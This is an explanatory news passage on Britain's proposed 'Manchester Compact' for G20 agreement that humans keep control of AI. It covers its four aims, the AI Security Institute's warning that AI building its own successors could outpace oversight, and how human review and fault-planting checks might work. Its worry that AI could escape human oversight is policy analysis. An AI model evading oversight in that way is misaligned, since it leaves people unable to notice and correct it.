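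Governments are now discussing human control of AI on a larger scale. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

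- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's main concern is AI that builds its own successors with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had warned him that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

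Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, but the proposal does not yet specify what a human reviewer would have to do. If countries took that to mean a person must approve every change, engineers would face far more code than they could read, and many would probably approve it without reading it. The aim that people can tell when AI is going wrong is more promising, because an inspector could plant faults and check whether people notice them. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

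Britain hopes that the G20 countries will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. The United States may not agree, since President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
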